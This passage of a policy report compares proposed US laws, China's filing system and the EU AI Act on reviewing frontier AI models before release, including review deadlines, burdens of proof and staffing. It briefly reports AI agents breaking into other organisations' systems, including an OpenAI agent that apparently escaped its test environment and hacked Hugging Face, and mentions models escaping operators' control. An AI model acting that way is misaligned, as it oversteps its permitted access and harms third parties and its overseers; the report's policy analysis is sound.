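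The administration's best defence is that it had to act before it could be certain. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was unusually good at finding software flaws, and a credible partner then reported that the public could reach some of those abilities. Preventing a serious attack could justify a few days' interruption, even if it proved unnecessary. The government also reversed its decision fairly quickly, once Anthropic had blocked the technique and CAISI had tested the fix.

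A small original danger would also explain a quick reversal. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Officials may have had classified evidence he did not know about, but without written reasons, outsiders could not tell whether the action was a justified precaution or a mistake.

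Critics also suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated them. The restriction on GPT-5.6 two weeks later is some evidence against this suspicion, since it suggests that officials were applying a similar capability test to Anthropic's main rival. But the government sent OpenAI a request and Anthropic a legal order. Anthropic's reported refusal to withdraw Fable voluntarily might explain the difference, but so might its quarrel with the administration. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained that officials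 were deciding "company by company" who got access to the newest model, without any law or process, according to AsiaOne.

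## What review periods and procedures do the proposed US laws contain?

Trahan's bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create a legal process for suspending a dangerous AI model, but developers could still release new models without prior government approval. Two other bills would give government testers access to models 21 or 45 days before release, but apparently no power to block the release. Senate negotiators have considered a power to block releases, but they had published no text by mid-September 2026. A December 2024 bill included an approval procedure with 90 days for each review, but it did not specify what would happen if the reviewer missed that deadline.

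None of the 2025 and 2026 bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass before its two-year term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

### The main proposals

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, introduced by Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues, would let a new office in the Commerce Department prohibit a model's release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal called for licensing in their 2023 framework, but their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would require testing instead.

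Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, wrote two bills in 2026. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, from July, would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model 21 days before release. His Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, proposed in September, would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, which would get access to a model 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

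A House group led by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. In July they turned one part of it into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays Reuters' account of the talks. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October.

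A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban needs no review deadline, although officials would still have to decide which systems it covered.

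The first table compares what would happen before release.

| Proposal | Models covered | What the developer provides | Time before release | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill (2024) | Over 10²⁶ training operations, and either general-purpose or built for biology, chemistry, nuclear or cyber work | Notice, and results of a test the government designed | 90-day review after the office accepts the notice | No rule |
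| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Participation in testing; code, data and weights on request | No limit set | No rule |
| Warner, July 2026 | Models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks posing serious national risks | Access, including weights | 21 days | Developer may release |
| Warner, September 2026 | New models from frontier developers | Access and a safety plan | 45 days | No approval step reported |
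| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Great American AI Act draft | New frontier models | A public report | None | Not applicable |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | A public report | None | Not applicable |

The second table compares the powers to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who decides | Ground for blocking | Challenge | Status |
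|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill | A Commerce under secretary | Insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risk | New review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Expired January 2025 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | No approval decision | Developer has not taken part in testing | None set out | Sent to Senate committee, September 2025 |
| Warner, July | No power to block | Fines for withholding access | Seven days to correct a violation | Introduced |
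| Warner, September | Board sets binding standards | None reported | None reported | Cruz blocked quick passage on 29 September |
| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft | Government; extent of power undecided | Model judged unsafe | Federal court | Still in negotiation at the end of September |
| Great American AI Act draft | Licensed auditors check compliance | None reported | None reported | Discussion draft |
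| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Departmental hearing, then federal court | Sent to two House committees, July 2026 |
| Anthropic draft | Federal court | Imminent catastrophic risk | Government must persuade the court first | Circulated privately, then leaked |
| Sanders–Casar | Congress, through a ban | Superintelligence | Not reported | Introduced September 2026 |

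Three of the bills set the same size threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations during training. This threshold is easy to check, and developers know before training whether the law will apply, but it could miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to smaller models as training became more efficient. Warner's July bill uses capabilities instead, which fit the danger better, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the bill requires testing.

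It is unclear whether the bills will pass. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. On 29 September, Cruz was still working on his bill, and House Speaker Mike Johnson left a White House meeting with AI executives without committing to any legislation. In November, members of both parties formed a caucus to write AI safety laws, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*.

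### The 90-day review of 2024

The Romney bill has expired, but it sets out a review from beginning to end. The new office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A developer would run the test itself, then send the office the results and a written notice that it wanted to release the model.

The under secretary in charge could then decide whether to open a review. Staff would score the results against a standard rubric and could ask for more material. They would have 90 days from accepting the notice to finish, and five more days to tell the developer the outcome. If they found that the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks, the under secretary could prohibit the release but would have to explain why. The developer could fix the problem and ask for a second review, or appeal to the Commerce Secretary. Either would take up to 90 more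 days.

As in drug approval, the company does most of the testing and the government checks it. Ninety days is more realistic for checking tests than for testing a model from scratch. But the office would depend on how hard the developer had tried to find problems. It also could not require tests for anything outside the listed risks, so a model that tended to escape its operators' control would pass unless that tendency also showed up as a listed risk, such as a cyber risk.

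The bill sets no limit on how long the office may take to accept a notice, so a slow official could delay the start of the 90 days. It also specifies no consequence if the review runs late. The Supreme Court held in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that missing a statutory deadline does not by itself take away an agency's power to act, so a developer could probably still face a prohibition after the 90 days end.

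The bill does not clearly require the developer to wait for the review to finish. It makes it a crime to release a model that the under secretary "has prohibited", but no clause forbids release while a review is under way. Romney and his colleagues presumably expected regulations to settle this, since the bill lets the Commerce Secretary set timelines for its requirements. Without such a regulation, a developer could send its notice and release the model the next day, before the review was complete.

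The bill is clearer about what counts as dangerous. Staff would compare what a person could do with the model to what they could do without any frontier model large enough for the law to cover. This would have mattered in the dispute over Fable 5, when Anthropic argued that other AI models could find the same software flaws. Under the Romney bill, that argument would fail if the other models were also above the size threshold. The rule stops developers from excusing a dangerous model by pointing to other covered models that are equally dangerous, but it could also keep a model off the market when withholding it would protect nobody.

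Also in 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed a dedicated agency that would issue permits for the most powerful systems. Developers would clearly have to wait for a permit, whereas the Romney bill left open whether they had to wait.

### Access without approval

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill initially appears stricter than the Romney bill. It would ban the release of any covered model whose developer did not take part in an Energy Department testing programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights.

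But the bill sets no pass mark and does not provide for the department to approve or refuse a model. The department would give the developer a report on the risks it found, and the developer could apparently release the model anyway. The bill also does not define when a developer has finished taking part. A company could argue that it complied as soon as it handed over the model and so need not delay release. An official could reply that the company must wait for the tests to end, and the bill sets no limit on how long they last.

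This vagueness is more understandable in a temporary programme meant to gather evidence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days of the law's enactment. A year later, Hawley still wanted mandatory testing before release. Roll Call noted that he called for it on national security grounds in a newspaper article on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill.

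Warner's July bill sets a firmer timetable. The developer would have to give the NSA access at least 21 calendar days before putting the model on the market, and could release it on day 22. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* that the developer would need no approval and would not have to fix anything the testers found.

Under that bill, a developer that withheld access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without security guidance from the NSA. The guidance is supposed to be voluntary, yet the total fine depends on when the agency provides it. But the Attorney General must first give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and grant access, so a company could break the rule, sell the model until it received a warning, and then comply without paying anything.

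The September bill would more than double the access period, to 45 days, about six times as long as the week CAISI had with each of two Claude models before their release. The bill would also let the new board set enforceable technical standards, a power the July bill did not include. Developers would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident to the government, but only 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

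On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. His objection did not defeat the bill itself, and Warner promised to keep pushing for it, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

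The effect of an access period depends on the testers' capacity. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, warns that mandatory evaluation under one proposed framework would have real force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Under that framework, CAISI would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Warner's 45 days would have the same limitation, because a tester too busy to start until day 40 would have five days.

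Even without the power to block a release, officials could act on bad test results. They could ask the developer to wait, as they did with GPT-5.6, or use export controls, as Lutnick did with Fable 5. An access law would give them better evidence for such decisions. But unless Congress also wrote rules for acting on that evidence, developers would face the same uncertainty about standards, time limits and appeals as they did in June.

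### Release first, suspension later

The House proposals put more weight on audits than on testing before release. Under the Great American AI Act draft, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a safety framework, and private auditors would check that they followed it. Cybersecurity Dive reported that CAISI would certify these auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organisations. The *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says developers would publish a report on a new model's risks before or when they release it. The government would have no guaranteed time to read the report before the model's release.

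The FRONTIER Act "provides legislative text for one part" of that draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Every developer of a model above the size threshold would have to publish risk reports. Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also need a safety framework and an annual audit. The largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over three years, would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess their safety continuously.

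The verifier would report at least every six months, which is slow compared with the pace of releases. But if it decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes this as a bill about visibility with "a big stick attached".

To enforce the rules, the Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model. The order could cover public release as well as training and use inside the company, which the Romney bill did not cover. The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step, giving written reasons, if the danger was too urgent.

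A provisional order would last 45 days at most. To keep the model offline longer, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with a written finding. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on fresh evidence. Every order would have to state the conditions that would end it and describe any repair that would make the model safe enough. The Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift the order. Anthropic had none of these guarantees when it lost the right to offer Fable 5 to foreigners.

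If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order until the department has decided the case. If the department missed its hearing deadline, the provisional order would eventually expire, and the department could issue another only on materially different facts. The expiry rule gives officials a strong reason to finish on time, but a slow hearing could put a dangerous model back in use.

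The "imminent" requirement may also be easier to meet than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. On a literal reading, only the risk has to be present, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon over the next two years might qualify on the day of its release. A court might instead require a danger of harm in the near future, which would let the government use the power less often.

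Congress would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Under this rule, Lutnick's June directive would have been unenforceable if it was based on such a risk. However, he could have cited another reason, such as ordinary export policy or Chinese access to Mythos 5, and argued that the rule did not apply. Since his letter contained no facts about the danger, a court would have struggled to determine his real reason.

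The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning audits of catastrophic risk, including any requirement to get approval before release. If it passed, the United States would have no federal approval regime, and states could not create their own. Before the Senate wrote its bill, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for a national minimum that would leave states free to go further.

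Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to a different department, Homeland Security. The department could order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous, according to POLITICO's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would have to build the technical means to obey these orders.

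### One model under two bills

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model without noticing a serious weakness in its safeguards that would let a determined user get help making a pathogen. Suppose also that regulations under the Romney bill make the developer wait, that the office takes ten days to accept the notice, and that each official uses all the time allowed. The table shows how the model's review would proceed under the Romney bill and the FRONTIER Act, counting from the day the developer is ready to release it.

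| Day | Romney bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Developer submits test results and notice | Developer publishes its report and releases the model |
| 10 | Office accepts the notice and starts the 90 days | Public is using the model |
| 15 | Staff are reviewing the results | Verifier finds the weakness |
| 18 | | Verifier alerts the Commerce Secretary |
| 19 | | Secretary issues a provisional order without warning; developer withdraws the model |
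| 29 | | Last day for the developer to request a hearing, which it does |
| 59 | | Department must decide the case |
| 64 | | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 100 | Review must end | |
| 105 | Last day to tell the developer that release is prohibited | |
| 154 | | A final order issued on day 64 lapses unless renewed |
| 195 | Secretary must decide an appeal filed on day 105 | |

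Under the Romney bill, if the review catches the weakness, nobody outside the company uses the faulty model. If the developer fixes the model and requests a second review on day 120, it might not get an answer until day 215, seven months after the model was first ready.

The FRONTIER Act would let the public use the model for 19 days, and a user could do serious harm in that time. But a repair could bring the model back much sooner. If the developer fixed the weakness and applied on day 40 to have the order lifted, it would get an answer by day 54, when the model would have been offline for 35 days.

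If the model had no weakness, the FRONTIER Act would cause no delay, while the Romney review could take 105 days to reach the same result. Reviewers might finish sooner for most models, but a developer could not rely on that. If the model did have a weakness and the company published its weights on day 0, an order on day 19 could not retrieve the downloaded copies, so only a review before release would offer much protection.

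### Agency approval or a court order

The proposals differ on whether officials can block a model themselves or must first persuade a judge. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary act without going to court first. The Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would reportedly let a company challenge a block in federal court, which suggests that officials could act first under that draft too. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk before it could block a model, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

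American merger law is closer to Anthropic's draft, because the authorities usually have to ask a court to stop a deal once the waiting period is over. The court requirement protects companies from an official who acts out of personal hostility or under political pressure. A judge with lifetime tenure has less to fear from the White House than a Commerce official does, and the government has to put its evidence in writing before anyone loses access to the model. The events of June 2026 make this a strong argument for requiring a court order.

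Cruz seems to share the concern. He told the Senate that he would prefer a role for "independent judges" to the powers in Warner's bill. It is unclear from this remark whether judges would approve a block in advance or only review it later.

A court is less suited to judging technical evidence quickly. Few judges know how to assess a jailbreak or a test of a model's biological knowledge, so each side would bring experts, and the developer's experts would know the model better. A merger can wait while the court hears the case, but a released model stays in use unless the judge suspends it at the start. In an emergency, federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without waiting for a trial, but a judge acting that fast would have little more evidence than the official who requested the order.

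Letting an agency act first has the opposite problem, because a company can suffer most of the damage before a judge hears its case. Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the provisional order lapsed or the Secretary withdrew it, the developer might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful, so a suspension as short as Fable 5's could end without one.

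The hearing inside the department would give the developer some protection, since the Secretary would have to share all the information behind the order. But the Secretary would appoint the hearing officer and make the final decision. A better arrangement would let the Secretary suspend a model at once, then require a judge to confirm the suspension within, say, seven days. The government could still respond to an emergency, and a suspension based on a weak case would end in a week instead of 45 days.

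### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when tests are inconclusive, which they often are. METR's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, left wide uncertainty about what the models could do. With results like these, a developer could not release its model if it had to prove the model safe, but could if the government had to prove it dangerous.

Drug companies in the United States bear the burden of proof, so the FDA refuses a drug if the evidence is not good enough. The Romney bill only partly follows that example. The developer would have to run the tests and submit the results, but the under secretary could prohibit release only after determining that the model posed an insufficiently mitigated risk. The under secretary would have no clear power to refuse a model because of uncertainty about its risk.

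At the departmental hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to show that the order rested on "adequate evidence", a phrase the bill does not define. In court, the burden would shift to the developer and be harder to meet, because the judge could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. In practice, the judge would ask whether the Secretary considered the evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, even if the judge would have decided differently.

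Anthropic's draft would leave the burden of proof on the government in court. The weight of that burden depends on what the government must prove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that suspending a model does society 100 units of harm and would prevent a disaster that does 10,000. Suspension is then worthwhile whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. A judge who required proof that the disaster was more likely than not would leave the model in use even at a 40% chance, with an expected harm of 4,000 units. Requiring proof only that a serious risk existed could allow suspension at a much lower probability.

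Developers have a fair objection to bearing the whole burden of proof. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help with something terrible, so a regulator that demanded such proof could refuse every model. The burden would be more reasonable if the law named the tests a developer had to pass and the level of risk it had to stay below. The FRONTIER Act partly does this by having its verifiers assess whether a model's expected benefits would outweigh its catastrophic risks, but no one can yet measure either reliably.

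Who should bear the burden of proof also depends on whether the model has been released. Before release, the developer has the model, the staff who built it and its training records, so it can produce evidence more cheaply than the government can. After release, customers depend on the model, and the government is the one seeking a change. Congress could therefore require developers to show before release that their models had passed specified tests, and require the government to justify any later suspension.

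## How do China and the European Union check models before release?

China requires companies to complete a government filing before they offer many generative AI services to the public, and 1,245 services had done so by the end of October 2026. Officials mainly check whether a service produces forbidden or offensive content. The European Union requires developers to notify a regulator about their most capable models, but they do not need approval to release them. The European rules cover catastrophic risks, but the developer decides whether its model is safe enough to release.

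### China's two filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, runs the filing system under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can develop and use a powerful model internally without filing. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that the duty to file applies to services with "social mobilisation capabilities or public opinion attributes". That phrase is vague, but a chatbot open to everyone would almost certainly qualify.

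In practice, companies treat a completed filing as permission to launch, although the Chinese term for the procedure, *bei'an*, means only putting something on record.

Most AI products in China need two filings. *Cybersecurity 2026*, by Yin, Deng and colleagues, lawyers at Fangda Partners, describes an algorithm filing with the central Cyberspace Administration of China and a separate generative AI filing with its provincial office. The algorithm filing comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in 2022. Those rules also require a security assessment, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), a law firm's guide to Chinese AI regulation.

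For China's generative AI filing, a company first tests its service against an official standard, or hires someone to do it, and writes a report. The provincial office examines the report and can also test the model by asking it questions. The national office then completes the filing.

### Test questions and pass rates

China's cybersecurity standards committee published the detailed requirements in February 2024 as *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A national standard with the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took over in November 2025 and kept the same general method. The main tests in the 2024 version were:

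| What the company tests | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the listed risks | 1,000 questions, from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | A bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | A bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

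The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive. It includes questions about China's political system, history and culture.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes calls to overthrow the state but also terrorism, violence and pornography. The other four are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and answers too unreliable for uses such as medicine.

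These tests are quick. A person spending two minutes on each of 1,000 answers would finish in about 33 hours, so several people could do it in a day. The result would also be fairly precise, since a measured pass rate of 90% on 1,000 random questions has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

But a 90% pass rate is far too low for catastrophic risks. If a model gives a forbidden answer to one request in ten, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one. That may be tolerable for a rude remark, but not for instructions that would help someone make a pathogen.

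The bigger difference is that Chinese companies check whether a service answers a prepared list of questions acceptably, while testers of catastrophic risk look for anything dangerous that a skilled and persistent user could get the model to do. The 2024 document told companies to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or with biological or chemical weapons, but none of the tests in the table measures those abilities.

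### How long a filing takes

The 2022 algorithm rules give officials 30 working days to complete an algorithm filing once they have all the documents. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the generative AI filing, so a company can't tell from the law when it will be able to launch.

Accounts of waiting times are scarce. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model failed the first time for unclear reasons and passed the second time, and that the process took months. This is only one company's experience, but it suggests that a review can be slow even if the test is quick, especially when officials don't explain a failure.

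The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals instead. Cui (2025) reports the CAC's figures for 2023 and 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total for 2025, and the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives the latest.

| Date | Services with a completed filing | Average added per month since the previous row |
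|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 20 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 50 |

The number of services completing the process varies a lot within a year. It was 48 in January and February 2026, 124 in July and August, according to Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and 133 in September and October.

These figures count approvals and don't measure how long each service waits. If 133 services complete the process every two months, the CAC could announce the same totals whether reviews take four months on average or eight. About 266 services would be under review at any time in the first case, and about 532 in the second.

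The CAC also saves work by requiring only a lighter registration with the local office, instead of the full process, for products that simply call a model with a completed filing. By the end of October, 955 products had registered this way.

Even so, many products break the rules. In July 2026 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is over six times the number of services and apps that had completed either procedure by October. Checks before launch therefore seem to be only part of how China controls AI, though some of the 14,000 may have broken other rules.

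### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in three of the US bills.

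A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when a model meets this condition. *Article 52*, as published on the Commission's site, allows two weeks from when the model crosses the threshold or when "it becomes known" that it will. The second trigger can come much earlier because developers allocate computing power well in advance, according to *Recital 112* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory notes. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before it has a model to test.

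The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. The missing deadline matters less than it would in an approval system, because the developer can release the model while it waits, provided it meets the duties for systemic-risk models.

Those duties include testing the model and reducing its risks. The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The Code's chapter on severe risks, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires every signatory to assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These are much closer to the risks the US proposals address than China's question lists are.

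### What arrives before launch

Signatories to the Code write a general safety framework and then a Model Report on each model, which they send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. Suppose a developer realises on 1 February 2027 that a planned model will cross the threshold, and wants to release it on 1 June. If it uses all the time allowed and there are no public holidays, the dates are:

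| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks | 15 February |
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 15 March |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it | 22 March |
| Finish the full risk assessment | Before release | 1 June |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 1 June |
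| Give it the full report after an interim one | Up to 15 business days later | 22 June |

The last row applies only if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the interim report to explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. The interim report can leave out the test results and the sample answers from the model that the full report must include. The AI Office could therefore receive the developer's explanation on launch day and the supporting evidence three weeks later.

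Even if a developer submits its report on time, officials are not guaranteed time to read it before the model's public release. These deadlines all bind the developer and none requires the AI Office to decide anything, so they are not review deadlines.

After release, the developer must keep the report up to date and send each update to the AI Office within five business days of completing it. It must usually update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

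The Code requires the developer to judge a model's risks against criteria it set in advance, include a safety margin, and hold the model back if the risks are unacceptable. The developer must also normally bring in independent testers and allow enough time for the tests, usually at least 20 business days. But the developer's own managers decide when the safety work is good enough.

### Enforcement since August 2026

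The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). After incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

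So far the Commission has mainly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request gets another, and then risks a fine.

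In October, Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over two of the agent incidents. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

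Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, the law has a gap before testing is finished, when a model's abilities are least understood. The Code is broader, since its signatories agree to manage risks throughout development. But the Code is voluntary, and if a company left it, a regulator would have to rely on the Act. China's filing system has a similar gap because it exempts internal use.

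The AI Office is also short of people. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for an AI safety unit of 100 people. They assumed the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

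### Who pays for a slow review

Slow review by officials delays a company's release in China but not in the EU, where companies don't have to wait for approval. The public in the EU may therefore use a dangerous model for weeks before anyone in government has read the report on it. The threat of a recall reduces this danger, except for models whose weights people can download.

China's record shows that a government can approve AI products in large numbers, but it is much weaker evidence that a government could do so with thorough tests. At the pace of September and October 2026, China would complete about 800 filings a year. If a proper test for catastrophic risks takes ten people four weeks, and each tester works 46 weeks a year, testing all of them would take nearly 700 people.

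A law limited to the most capable models would need far fewer staff. If 15 companies each released four such models a year, the same tests would take about 52 people. That is more than the EU's evaluation unit had in July, but about half the technical staff of UK AISI. This scenario uses invented numbers, and a real reviewer would also need spare staff for months when several companies launched models at once. Still, prior approval with serious testing seems feasible if the law covers dozens of models a year, but probably not if it covers every chatbot.

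## When should the clock start, and what if the model changes during the review?

A review clock for AI should start when testers have a complete application and can use a fixed version of the model. If the developer then changes that version substantially, testers should get a guaranteed minimum number of extra days. The United States has long-standing rules for starting and extending reviews of drugs, mergers and foreign investments, but drugs and deals rarely change as quickly as AI models.

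As with the NRC's two 18-month limits, a review deadline means little until the law defines when it starts. Suppose a law gives an AI reviewer 45 days, and a developer applies on 1 March. Staff take ten days to check the application, and engineers need another five to get the model running on a secure system. If the count starts with the application, the review ends on 15 April and testers have 30 days with the model. If it starts once the model is running, testers have 45 days and the developer waits until 30 April.

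### Drug applications

When a company applies to sell a new drug, the FDA has 60 days to decide whether to "file" the application. Filing means the agency has found the application "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review", according to the eCFR's *Filing an NDA and receiving an ANDA*. Under draft FDA guidance, the agency may refuse to file an application that on its face lacks required information.

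For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA's goal of six or ten months runs from the end of those 60 days, according to FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. The company therefore waits about eight or twelve months in total. For other new drug applications, the same goals run from the day the FDA receives the application, so two applications that arrive on the same day with a ten-month goal can have deadlines two months apart.

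FDA staff cannot postpone the deadline by taking longer over the first check, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) sets the filing date at day 60. NRC staff have more control, because their clock starts only when the acceptance review ends. An AI law could copy the FDA's automatic start but allow five working days instead of 60 days.

The FDA also encourages companies to meet its staff at least two months before applying, to agree on what a complete application will contain. A company may then send a few minor items up to 30 days after applying, but not the full report of a major clinical trial. If the FDA refuses to file an application and the company insists on a review anyway, staff will still review it, but they generally won't ask the company questions or read its amendments.

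The FDA may extend the goal by three months if the company submits a "major amendment" during the review. Examples include a large new safety study, a major re-analysis of an old one, or a new programme of strict controls on a risky drug's use. The FDA can extend the goal only once per review cycle, and should normally do so only if the new material could fix the application's problems and lead to approval in that cycle. Otherwise, the FDA turns the drug down and the company can resubmit, which starts a new clock of two or six months depending on how much has changed.

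Under the goals letter, staff may also extend the goal by three months if they discover that they need to inspect a factory the company left off its list. A similar AI rule could cover a developer that forgot to mention a tool its model would be able to use.

The FDA's approach is sensible, but it mostly deals with new evidence about the same drug, because a drug rarely changes during its review.

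### Mergers and foreign investments

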